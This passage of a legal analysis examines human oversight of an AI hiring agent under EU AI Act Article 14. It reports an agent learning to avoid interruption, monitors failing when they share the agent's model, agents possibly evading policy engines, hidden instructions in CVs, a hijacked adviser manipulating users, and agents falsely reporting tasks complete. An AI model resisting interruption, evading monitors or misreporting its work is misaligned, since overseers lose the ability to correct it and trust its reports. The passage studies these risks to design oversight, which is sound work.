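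Compulsory approval would also be less protective than it sounds. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands put to them, and a recruiter who has to click through 200 rejections would probably do no better. The recruiter would be more likely to notice the error in a single review of the whole batch that showed the ranking, the requirement the agent applied and a sample of rejected files. The provider could reserve individual approval for rare and severe steps, such as permanently deleting a file.

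On balance, the narrow reading is right about the word "output", because the Act consistently separates outputs from their effects. But it does not cover everything the provider must build, since paragraphs 1 and 3 also require effective oversight suited to the system's autonomy. The middle reading is consistent with all of these provisions and does not require the impossible. Article 15(4) gives providers another reason to prepare for reversal, because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors. It mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this but does not require them.

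### Other rules that reach the consequences

Other provisions deal with what happens after a harmful output, but none fully fills the gap. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform deployers. These remedies all concern the system. The Act defines a recall, for example, as returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider could correct the hiring agent's misreading of the job requirement, as Article 20 requires, without anyone contacting the applicants the agent has already rejected.

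Applicants themselves can demand an explanation from the employer, as deployer, under Article 86. This right applies if a decision based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. An applicant could use the explanation to show that the agent misread the requirement, but Article 86 does not oblige the employer to change the result.

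Article 22 of the GDPR already applies and comes closest to a right of reversal. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, and Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

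An employer that lets its agent send rejections overnight with no human involvement therefore has a legal problem before Article 14 begins to apply. The duty falls on the employer because it decides why and how to process the data. But the employer can technically meet that duty only if the provider has built the agent so that a person can review a rejection and reopen the file. The middle reading would require much the same of the provider directly.

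The GDPR right also depends on the applicant knowing that something went wrong. An applicant who gets a rejection may never ask who made the decision. The recruiter is better placed to find all 200 applicants in the agent's log and correct the errors without waiting for complaints.

If the agent stores past rejections and uses them to rank later candidates, even restoring every file does not remove the mistake's effect on later rankings. The next evening's ranking could then repeat the error with a different group of applicants.

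## Systems that keep learning after deployment

People use the word "learning" for three processes. First, some systems use the cases they handle to adjust their weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Second, an agent with memory keeps its weights fixed but stores text about earlier runs, which the software around the model adds to later input. An agent that uses stored rejections to rank new candidates is learning in this loose sense. Third, in retraining, the provider trains a new version on newer data and sends it to customers as an update.

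| Process | What changes | When | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in use | The model | After each case or batch of cases | Restore a saved copy of the weights |
| Memory | The stored text | During or after each run | Delete the entry or restore a saved copy of the store |
| Retraining by the provider | The model, and often the software around it | With each release | Reinstall the previous release |

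Today's agents mostly rely on memory to learn after deployment. *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) explains that their model weights are normally frozen during operation. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) distinguishes facts that an agent saves in a dedicated store from material it recalls from earlier conversations. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are among the products that use one or both kinds of memory unless the user opts out. An employer could therefore deploy an agent with memory without having asked for that feature.

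### How learning weakens the overseer's powers

The understanding of a system that Article 14(4) requires can become partly outdated even if nobody installs an update. For example, a hiring agent may be deployed in January with an empty memory and instructions that describe the agent as the provider tested it. By June, it has stored notes from a hundred evenings and ranks people differently. A recruiter who learned in January that the agent overrates long CVs may still be looking for that fault and miss a newer one.

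Reversing a rejection does not remove what the agent learned from it. If the agent wrongly treated a certificate as compulsory and saved a note that the employer does not want people without one, the recruiter has to find and delete the note as well as reopen the candidate's file. If the agent also recalls old conversations, it may pick up the same mistake from them. If the system updates its weights, the recruiter has no note to delete, and the provider would have to restore an earlier copy of the weights, which also discards everything useful the system has learned since.

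Even after a successful stop, an agent can repeat the same error when it is restarted, so whoever restarts it needs to know which version is safe. Suppose a recruiter uses an agent that runs every night, and the software copies the agent's memory each evening before the run. The agent saves a mistaken note on Monday night, and the recruiter stops it on Thursday morning. Tuesday's and Wednesday's copies both contain the note, so the recruiter needs Monday's copy or an older one. But the recruiter can only know this if a log shows when the note first appeared.

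### Learning from the interruptions themselves

A learning system can also learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In their example, a warehouse robot can either sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching is more valuable. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot earns no reward during these interruptions, so it may learn to stay inside, although its owner still wants the boxes fetched.

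Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which estimates the total reward to expect from then on. After the robot takes an action, receives a reward r and enters a new situation s′, it revises Q(s, a).

Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′]

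Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ the robot actually takes next]

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the robot does something else. Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning it learns the value of what the robot actually does, including when it is interrupted.

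An example adapted to the warehouse from one of the paper's proofs shows the difference. Let γ be 0.5 and α be 0.1. Work outside earns 1 per step and work inside earns 0.9. Without interruptions, going outside is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying inside is worth 1.8. Now suppose the robot steps outside and earns 1, and the operator then makes it stand idle for one step. Idling earns nothing, but the robot can resume work afterwards, so idling is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

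- Q-learning uses the best action available outside, worth 2. The new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2, the same as before.
- Sarsa uses the forced action, worth 1. The new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.95.

One interruption makes little difference. But if the operator steps in at least half the time, the value of going outside falls below 1.75, less than the 1.8 for staying in, and the Sarsa robot stops going out. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change they call Safe Sarsa, in which the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both end up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt them again.

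The proof holds only in the limit, for a robot that tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and a hiring agent will not have come close to that after six months. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can be made safe in this way. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models uses such methods, so a provider could not simply cite the theorem. An agent with a frozen model could drift in a similar direction through its notes, for instance by recording that the recruiter tends to halt searches of job boards.

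There is a more basic difference between the warehouse and the recruiter's office. The paper assumes that the robot's reward function is correct and that the interruption has nothing to do with the quality of its work. Rain is a good example. A recruiter, by contrast, usually overrides a ranking because it is wrong, and a system that ignored this would throw away the most useful information it gets. Nor is deleting every interrupted case a neutral solution, since the paper warns that this can introduce a bias of its own. If the recruiter mostly corrects rankings of people with unusual careers, deleting those cases leaves the agent to learn from conventional careers only. The provider has to decide which overrides carry a lesson. (Whether a system might go further and act to prevent a stop is a separate question.)

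### The Act's rules on change

Article 3(1) makes adaptiveness optional, since an AI system "may exhibit" it after deployment. The Act does not define learning. Recital 128 comes closest when it refers to systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which describes changes to an agent's memory about as well as changes to its weights. Article 14(3) ties oversight to a system's autonomy but does not mention adaptiveness. Nannini and colleagues treat the oversight requirement as covering both, which makes sense but goes beyond the wording.

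Under Article 15(4), the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn after deployment must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later input, which the Act calls feedback loops. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates such a loop in a lender's screening system that could rewrite its own rules. Analysts reviewed every case the system flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw nearly all the false alarms and very few of the misses. When the system accepted any change that reduced the errors analysts saw, it often learned to flag fewer cases. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

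The data were synthetic and the simulation contained no language model, but employers have the same blind spot. They meet the weak candidates the agent recommends but hardly ever hear about the strong ones it rejects, so an agent that learns from complaints will tend to become stricter.

Larger changes can require a new conformity assessment, the procedure in which the provider demonstrates that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) calls such a change a substantial modification. A change qualifies if it occurs after the system is on the market or in service, was not foreseen or planned in the provider's initial assessment, and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128 is slightly broader, covering changes that "may affect" compliance, and it treats the modified system as a new one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes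 that the concept comes from EU product law and that the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act have their own versions.

*Update Opacity* (2026) reads Article 3(23) to mean that a change of intended purpose is always a substantial modification, while a change that affects compliance is one only if the provider did not foresee it. The article's awkward wording allows this reading, which is the safer one for a provider to assume.

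Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description that includes the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe these changes too. The recruiter should therefore know how far the agent may change, but won't learn from the instructions which changes have happened by June.

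Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check whether it still complies. The results go to the provider, which may be in another country, and the recruiter may never see them. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) also criticises the Act for not stating what level of confidence a claim of conformity requires or how long the claim must hold. A provider can comply with the letter of Article 72 without setting a numerical threshold at which it would conclude that its agent had become a different system.

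### Whether a growing memory can be a substantial modification

Osmond and Jego argue that regulators misunderstand memory. An agent's software feeds stored text to an unchanged model, which in their view is not learning. A rule that required recertification because an agent "learns" would apply when the system "has not changed at all". They would rather have regulators examine the developer's decisions about what to store, what to retrieve and what the model should do with it. The Act's definitions give them some support, because stored notes look much more like input data than training data. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and input data as data on the basis of which the system produces an output.

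But Article 3(23) concerns changes to an AI *system*, and the model is only one part of the system. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes memory as a state made up of stored content, its structure and the policies governing how it may change. Two copies of the hiring agent with the same model but different memories can rank the same applicant first and fortieth, so they seem to differ in at least one respect that matters to Article 14.

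*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives another reason why the method used to change a system should not determine whether the change counts as a substantial modification. A deployer might steer a model with text prompts instead of training it further in order to argue that it has made no substantial modification, even if the effect is the same. A deployer could use memory in a similar way.

*Conformance as a Distribution* goes to the opposite extreme and treats any change to a system's recorded configuration as a substantial modification. If that record included memory, the hiring agent would need a new assessment nearly every morning. Counting every new note as a substantial modification would also ignore two of the conditions in Article 3(23), since most notes are of a kind the provider expected and do not affect compliance.

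Nannini and colleagues take a middle position: learning within a session, or retrieving stored documents, is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. Persistent memory that gradually shifts what an agent does is among their hardest cases. They trace the difficulty to the test for software changes in the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding manual on EU product law. The test has three conditions: the change alters function or performance in an unanticipated way, it creates a new or greater hazard, and someone makes the product available or puts it into service afterwards. The test was written for discrete updates, whereas persistent memory changes gradually, without anyone supplying the product again.

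The last condition matters less than they suggest, because Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification even if the system stays with its current deployer. Gradual change is a problem, though. On its own, each note might leave the agent lawful, but after three months the notes together might lead it to rank everyone with a career break lower.

It is better to judge the memory by how it affects the agent's results. A store of preferred interview times is foreseeable and harmless. A store of opinions about which applicants suit the employer can affect accuracy and bias, and if the provider set no limits on it, the accumulated change can be a substantial modification. A provider's statement that the agent will remember earlier runs should not be enough, because Article 43(4) requires the provider to have determined the changes in *performance* in advance, and that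 statement does not specify any.

Responsibility may then be disputed, because under Article 25 anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The vendor might argue that the recruiter's comments filled the memory. *FORGETMENOT* draws on a distinction between notes that a user asks an agent to keep and notes that the agent keeps by itself. The vendor has a decent argument if the employer deliberately loads its own selection rules into the store, but a poor one if the agent saved passing remarks because the vendor designed it to. Article 96 obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the article sets no timeline and that agents were not yet on the agenda.

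### The American model of planned change

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the Article 43(4) exception. Since the end of 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

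A plan of this kind for the hiring agent might let the provider retrain the model every quarter on recent applications. It would fix the test set in advance and let the provider release the new version only if accuracy did not fall and the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates did not widen. Otherwise the old version would stay in use. Nothing in the AI Act prevents a provider from writing such a plan under Annex IV, and doing so would be good practice.

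The main difference is that FDA staff review the plan before the device reaches patients, while the provider of a recruitment system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to see the planned changes before the agent starts work. The US statute also lets the FDA require a manufacturer to give notice if the device does not function as intended under the plan. Article 43(4) has no such condition, although the provider's duty of corrective action under Article 20 still applies. The United States has not extended its approach to every field. Akhtyamov points out that the model-risk guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 leaves out agentic AI.

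The FDA's approach works well for retraining, where the manufacturer can name each change and test it before release, but poorly for open-ended memory, because nobody can list in advance the notes an agent will write. A provider can make memory more predictable by restricting what it may contain. For example, a hiring agent might be allowed to store contact details and interview times but never a judgement about suitability. Akhtyamov similarly argues that if the provider fixes the set of possible edits to an agent's instructions and tools, and the rule for accepting them, it can document both before sale.

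### What a workable duty would include

The first step is to save a version of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. Nannini and colleagues call for regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. The snapshot should also identify the model, because a vendor may rent its model from another company, which may change it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests recording, under Annex IV, the date of each change, the person responsible, the justification and whether the change is a substantial modification. It would be impractical to decide whether every note the agent saves is a substantial modification, but a provider could decide this for each weekly snapshot.

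Versions are of limited use unless somebody compares them. The provider could keep 400 past applications as a fixed test, run the current agent on them every week, and stop the learning if more than 20 decisions (5%) differ from those of the assessed version. The comparison has to be with the assessed version because a comparison with the previous week can miss gradual change. If four more decisions change each week, the weekly difference is always 1%, but after six weeks 24 decisions differ from those of the assessed version, which is over the limit.

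Choosing the limit is difficult. In Akhtyamov's simulation, a gate tested each proposed change on past cases and refused it if more than 0.5% of the previously correct answers became wrong. The gate let through 144 of 7,449 proposals. None of those increased errors on a second set of past cases, though the two sets were so alike that this was a weak test. Without the gate, the system adopted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful. But in the most demanding scenario, the gate blocked the correct repair in half the runs, and doubling the limit stopped this.

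The test's expected answers must also be current. When Akhtyamov changed the legal rule but left the old expected answers in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. If employment law changes, a person has to update the expected answers first, or the drift test will flag compliant behavior as a malfunction.

The provider should also keep a frozen fallback, a tested version with learning switched off that the recruiter can start after a stop and the employer can run while someone investigates. The fallback needs occasional retesting, because an old version may no longer work with a new database or apply the current rules. It does not help if the agent had the fault from the beginning.

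Overrides should stay out of training and memory until a person decides otherwise. When the recruiter reverses a rejection, the interface could ask whether the agent was wrong or whether there was another reason, such as a withdrawn vacancy. Only corrections of the agent's mistakes should reach the people who prepare the next version, and they should review a batch of them together before using any. The recruiter also needs a way to remove what the agent has already learned from the mistake. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) argues that users should be able to delete an agent's memory of an episode, and also to add episodes as warnings of what not to do. The wrongful rejection could become such a warning, provided that someone checks what the agent concludes from it. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority's 2026 guidance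 similarly says that memory containing personal data should have strict retention periods and permit erasure.

Article 14(4)(d) does not clearly require any of this, because a learned change is not an output. But such a requirement is easier to defend than a duty to undo effects in the outside world, because the memory and weights are inside the system and the provider decided how they would change. Together with Article 15(4) and the requirement of effective oversight, this makes a fairly strong case for giving the recruiter control over what the agent learns from an override. The recruiter cannot exercise that control well by reviewing files one at a time, because no single rejection would reveal a slow shift against people with career breaks, even if the shift is obvious when 400 rejections are compared.

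## Overseeing the system as a whole instead of each decision

Many commentators on Article 14 want system-level oversight, in which the overseer of an autonomous system sets its limits, watches its overall behaviour and intervenes when something looks wrong, without reviewing each output. They build on the idea that comparing 400 files can expose a fault that no single file would reveal. The alternative is per-decision oversight, in which a person reviews each output before it takes effect, or can at least intercept it.

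Some harms are visible only when the system is viewed as a whole. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a personal adviser, for finance or health, that an attacker has hijacked. Each suggestion looks helpful, but over time the agent steers the user through what it emphasises and how it frames the options. Safeguards that examine one exchange at a time would probably miss this. Aggregate results can hide other harms. If a hiring agent wrongly rejects one qualified applicant out of 200, the average barely changes.

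### In the loop, on the loop and in command

EU policy took up the usual vocabulary for this dispute in April 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group appointed by the Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines describe three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
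- With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation.
- With a human in command, a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides when and how to use it.

The group thought that the first arrangement was often neither possible nor desirable. Its guidelines are not binding, but recital 27 of the AI Act refers to them. Their passage on the human in command covers deciding how to use a system "in any particular situation", a phrase that also appears in the override duty in Article 14(4)(d). Its examples include deciding not to use the system and being able to override its decisions. The drafters may have taken the phrase from this passage, which describes the arrangement furthest removed from reviewing every output. The shared wording is modest evidence, since the legislature may have given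 the words a different meaning in a binding law.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that these labels are too ambiguous and redefines the first two by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if it produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A computer that acts only if someone approves has a gate, while one that acts unless someone vetoes it within a set time has a switch.

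On this account, the overseer in Article 14 always has a switch. A recruiter who must click "approve" before each rejection is part of the process, and clicking does not make them its overseer. Baum and Laux think the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, by contrast, most naturally calls for a gate. An employer may therefore need a person who takes part in the decision under the GDPR and a person who can correct the system under the AI Act. One recruiter can do both jobs, but will then be checking a process that includes their own work.

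Baum and Laux also divide switches by timing. In synchronous oversight, the person can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, the person reviews past operation, such as a weekly log, and corrects the system for the future. In anticipatory oversight, the person sets limits in advance and revises them later. Only synchronous oversight can change the decision at hand. Oversight can be synchronous even after a delay, as when a recruiter reviews a batch of held emails in the morning, but not if the recruiter only reads the log after the emails have gone out.

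### What the wording supports

The best textual argument for system-level oversight is Article 14(3), which ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If every system needed a person to review each output, its autonomy and context would make little difference to the oversight required. Paragraph 4 also describes what the overseer must be *enabled* to do. A recruiter can be able to override any ranking without looking at all of them.

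Bauer (2026) takes this view in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, arguing that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but not to be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. The guidelines give this reading little support, because under them human discretion has no bearing on whether a system is high-risk.

Nannini and colleagues reach a similar result through risk management. In their view, the Act does not always require human intervention before a decision. The provider must assess the risk that remains after its other safeguards, and prior approval is necessary only if that risk would be unacceptable without it. Reviewing an action afterwards is not enough if the action is irreversible or affects fundamental rights so seriously that the remaining risk is unacceptable. This reading gives paragraph 3 a practical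 effect, but it also lets the provider determine, through its own risk assessment, how much oversight it must build.

The argument for per-decision oversight rests on the phrase "in any particular situation". An overseer who sees only a monthly rejection rate cannot disregard one applicant's ranking, because the overseer does not know that the applicant exists. The post on Futurium takes this argument furthest. It maintains that each consequential action needs its own decision to permit it, refuse it or send it to a person, with a recorded reason. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data, whose calls are each harmless on their own but can together amount to theft.

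Even under this post's approach, a person would not review everything. The post says that a review queue that flags every event does not provide effective oversight. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post in the comments and points readers to an open-source tool for the purpose, compares the idea to fraud detection at a bank, where software scores every transaction and staff look at the small fraction that seems suspicious. Another commenter, Remy Wehrung, objects that the more important question is why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. Sirkkavaara replies that nobody can check the answer without a record of what the agent did with them.

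The two camps therefore disagree less than they first appear to. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. It probably would not satisfy even the letter, because paragraph 1 requires *effective* oversight. The camps still disagree about whether the overseer must be able to reach each decision, even if software chooses which ones the overseer sees.

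Legal scholars had noticed the gap before agents made it urgent. The title of Lena Enqvist's 2023 article on the proposed Act asks what human oversight means, when it should happen and who should carry it out. Article 14 now fairly clearly requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system while it is in use, but it does not specify how closely. According to Nannini and colleagues, Melanie Fink warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing the blame for failures that no person could realistically have prevented. She also sees a risk that safeguards elsewhere will weaken as reliance on the overseer grows.

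Fink's warning counts especially against a per-decision rule, because a recruiter who approves 200 rejections in half an hour has formally taken responsibility for all of them. But system-level oversight can have the same effect if the employer blames the recruiter for an error the dashboard could not show.

### Graduated approval

Nannini and colleagues propose a compromise in which the level of oversight depends on the action. Before an agent acts, software outside the model estimates the risk from the type of action and the current circumstances, then selects later review, live monitoring or prior approval. In their example, an agent uses a model that scores people's creditworthiness. A score close to the cut-off needs closer oversight than one far from it, because a small error would change the result.

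They distinguish permission, which is whether the agent may take an action at all, from authority, which is who must make an informed judgement about the action first. A system that only blocks forbidden actions addresses permission but not authority. In April 2026 they wrote that no existing software for controlling running agents met this standard.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* shows how part of this oversight could work. A program called a policy engine intercepts each proposed action and checks it against the organisation's rules. The engine can allow the action, hold it until a person approves it or it is corrected, or end the task. It also keeps a short running record of each task, with details such as how many steps the agent has taken, whether anyone has approved them and how sensitive the data were. It can therefore let an agent send emails but require approval once the agent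 has opened a confidential file. An ordinary access rule cannot do this because it applies to each action separately.

Each rule gives the action a score between 0 and 1 for the probability of a violation. The engine combines them as follows:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Suppose the engine holds any rejection with a combined score above 0.5. An applicant falls just below the cut-off (0.3), has a career break (0.2) and resembles someone whose rejection the recruiter reversed last month (0.3). The combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.61, so the engine holds the rejection for the recruiter, although no single rule would have stopped it. An applicant with only the career break scores 0.2, and the rejection goes out.

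Combining the scores can also work against the provider. Ten rules that each give 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so an engine with many cautious rules will stop nearly everything. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore recommends running new rules for a while without enforcing them, to see how often they would intervene. In the paper's example product, from the company Kyvvu, the scores indicate how serious a concern is. Nobody has yet checked them against actual violations, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that six in ten such actions are wrong.

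The engine is an oversight measure, rather than just a record, only if it also checks actions before they happen and stops the agent when the engine itself fails. A program that only reads logs can raise an alarm but cannot prevent an action. Even if the engine meets both conditions, an agent that can write and run its own code may find a way around it, and the paper does not resolve this problem.

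Holding one action need not halt the whole run. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the software trace which later steps depend on the held action and let the others continue. While the recruiter decides about one borderline applicant, the agent can still arrange interviews with the three strongest candidates. It cannot fill the last interview place, because the borderline applicant might need it. Once the recruiter decides, the software checks the dependent steps again before they go ahead. Each approval then no longer blocks everything else, which removes one reason for employers to cut back on approvals.

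### The conditions of anticipatory oversight

In Baum and colleagues' anticipatory approach, the person responsible for the agent writes a "normative agenda" before the run. The agenda states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the triggers for handing control back to a person. For the hiring agent, the purpose might be to produce a fair shortlist by Friday, and a limit might forbid contact with an applicant's current employer. One consideration might be that a career break is not evidence about ability, and one trigger might be a vacancy for which fewer than five people qualify.

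Comparing the results with the agenda after a run can reveal commitments that nobody thought to write down. In their example, an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision. The researcher never told it to protect time for students and notices the omission only from the pattern.

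The approach depends on three properties of the agent's design, which Baum and colleagues match to Article 14(4).

| Property | What it requires | Matching point in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | The person can read the agent's actions against the agenda, including patterns across many actions | (a) understanding and monitoring |
| Articulability | The agenda can express reasons and exceptions, and not only fixed rules | (c) interpreting the output |
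| Modifiability | Changes to the agenda reach the agent reliably and soon enough | (d) and (e), together with technical limits and triggers that bring a person in |

Nothing in this scheme corresponds to point (b), on automation bias. This is a noticeable gap because a person who has written a careful agenda may be especially inclined to trust the agent that follows it.

The match with point (d) is the weakest of those they do make, because a revised agenda affects the next run, while the override duty concerns the output of the current one. Under Baum and Laux's own classification, anticipatory oversight cannot change an individual decision. Baum and colleagues partly solve this problem by combining the two forms of oversight, so that a trigger can hand a case to a person during the run. Meeting point (d) therefore depends almost entirely on the triggers, since without them the overseer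 could govern the agent's future conduct but not override anything it is about to do.

Baum and colleagues conclude that current agents do not appear to have the three properties in any demanding sense, and that organisations should postpone high-risk deployments that need them. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure in agents under live testing, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. Inspection that relies on such reports is of little use. Baum and colleagues leave the question of whether deploying anyway would breach Article 14 to be decided case by case under paragraph 3.

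Their account also assumes that one person is in charge of the agent. They do not extend it to institutions, which normally hold that role in recruitment. The employer decides on hiring policy, the recruiter runs the agent, and a compliance officer may set the outer limits. Somebody has to decide whose agenda prevails when they disagree.

Baum and colleagues leave open whether a deployer that writes an agenda substantially modifies the system and so legally becomes its provider. That seems unlikely if the provider designed and assessed the agent expecting deployers to set such limits, because a modification is substantial only if the provider did not foresee it. It is more plausible if the agenda gives the agent a new purpose or disables one of the provider's safeguards.

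### Both approaches applied to the recruitment agent

For the hiring agent, the employer would combine limits set in advance with approval for selected cases. The figures below are illustrative.

| Measure | Setting | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | €300 a night on job advertisements and CV databases | A search that repeats itself without end | Errors that cost the employer nothing, such as a wrongful rejection |
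| Volume limit | 50 rejections, then a pause | An error that affects everyone | The first 50 people affected |
| Approval | Any rejection within three points of the cut-off | Close decisions | Confident mistakes |
| Sampling | 30 random rejections from each batch of 200 | Frequent errors | Rare errors |
| Alarm | A rejection rate 15 percentage points above the usual level | Sudden changes | Faults that were there from the start |

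Graduated approval based on how close a score is to the cut-off works for uncertainty that shows up in the score, but misunderstandings often do not show up there. If the agent wrongly treats a certificate as compulsory, for example, it will give a qualified applicant without one a very low score. The rejection will look clear-cut, so it will never reach the recruiter.

Sampling helps here, but only with common errors. Suppose the recruiter examines 30 of the 200 rejections at random. If 20 of the 200 are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 97%. If only two are wrong, the chance falls to 28%. These figures assume that the recruiter recognises an error on seeing it, which the experiments with programmers suggest is optimistic. In either case, an individual applicant's file has a 15% chance of being examined, so sampling does little to protect a particular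 person, although it is a good way to judge the agent.

The recruiter's judgement may also become less independent over time. Baum and Laux give the example of a hospital doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that the doctor has come to assess risk in the same way. A recruiter who has read the agent's rankings for a year may come to favour unbroken careers, as the rankings do. The employer could ask the recruiter to assess some of the sampled files before seeing the agent's score. Baum and Laux recommend having a second person review the overall patterns, particularly where the frontline overseer takes part in the process.

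According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority applies a "rule of 2" to decide whether an agent needs human involvement at all. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of these: processing untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and autonomous action that affects individuals. The hiring agent combines them every night. It reads CVs and web pages written by strangers, which could contain hidden instructions to the model, has access to personnel files, and rejects people. The rule is an interpretation of the GDPR, not of Article 14, and does not specify how close the oversight must be. It does suggest a practical way to reduce the burden. If the agent only ranked candidates and left all rejections to the recruiter, it would take autonomous action affecting individuals to a lesser degree.

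### Whether AI may do the watching

A second AI system could monitor the agent by reading all 200 files and passing the doubtful ones to the recruiter. The Act's wording permits this kind of help, since Article 14(1) refers to interface tools and Article 14(4)(c) mentions tools for interpreting outputs. But Article 14(1) also requires that *natural persons* be able to oversee the system. If the recruiter sees only that the monitor found no problems, the recruiter oversees at most the monitor.

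Suppose ten of the 200 rejections are wrong. The monitor flags eight of them, along with 19 of the 190 correct ones. The recruiter has 27 files to read instead of 200, and nearly a third of them contain an error, compared with 5% of the whole batch. The other two errors are among the 173 files the monitor passed. If the recruiter also reads 20 of those at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two is about 22%.

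The monitor will do worse if it is built on the same model as the agent, because the two are likely to misunderstand the same things. Bauer includes this effect in his formula for the probability that someone can establish a failure, θ × (1 − ξκ). Here θ is the probability without any shared model, ξ is the extent to which the checker and the system rely on the same model, and κ is the share of errors they have in common. If θ is 0.8, ξ is 0.5 and κ is 0.4, the result is 0.64. In the example, the monitor would then catch about six of the ten errors instead of eight. Bauer developed the formula for liability contracts, and the numbers here are invented, but the same reasoning applies to monitoring. A provider that wants an independent check should use different models for the agent and the monitor.

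Wehrung also warns in the Futurium discussion that if the deployer cannot inspect the monitor, the opacity has only moved from the agent to the tool that supervises it. For a high-risk system, the overseer needs to know what the monitor looks for and how often it is wrong. Otherwise the recruiter cannot tell whether an empty queue means that nothing went wrong overnight or that the monitor is broken.

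The most defensible reading of Article 14 is that an AI monitor may filter the agent's output, issue warnings and even halt the agent, provided that a person can check and overrule both systems. The recruiter must be able to open any file, including those the monitor has passed. Article 14 does not allow the monitor's approval to be final, however accurate the monitor is, because the monitor would then replace the human overseer.

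### The draft European standard

A technical standard could settle much of this. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, the first part of a framework on trustworthy AI, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

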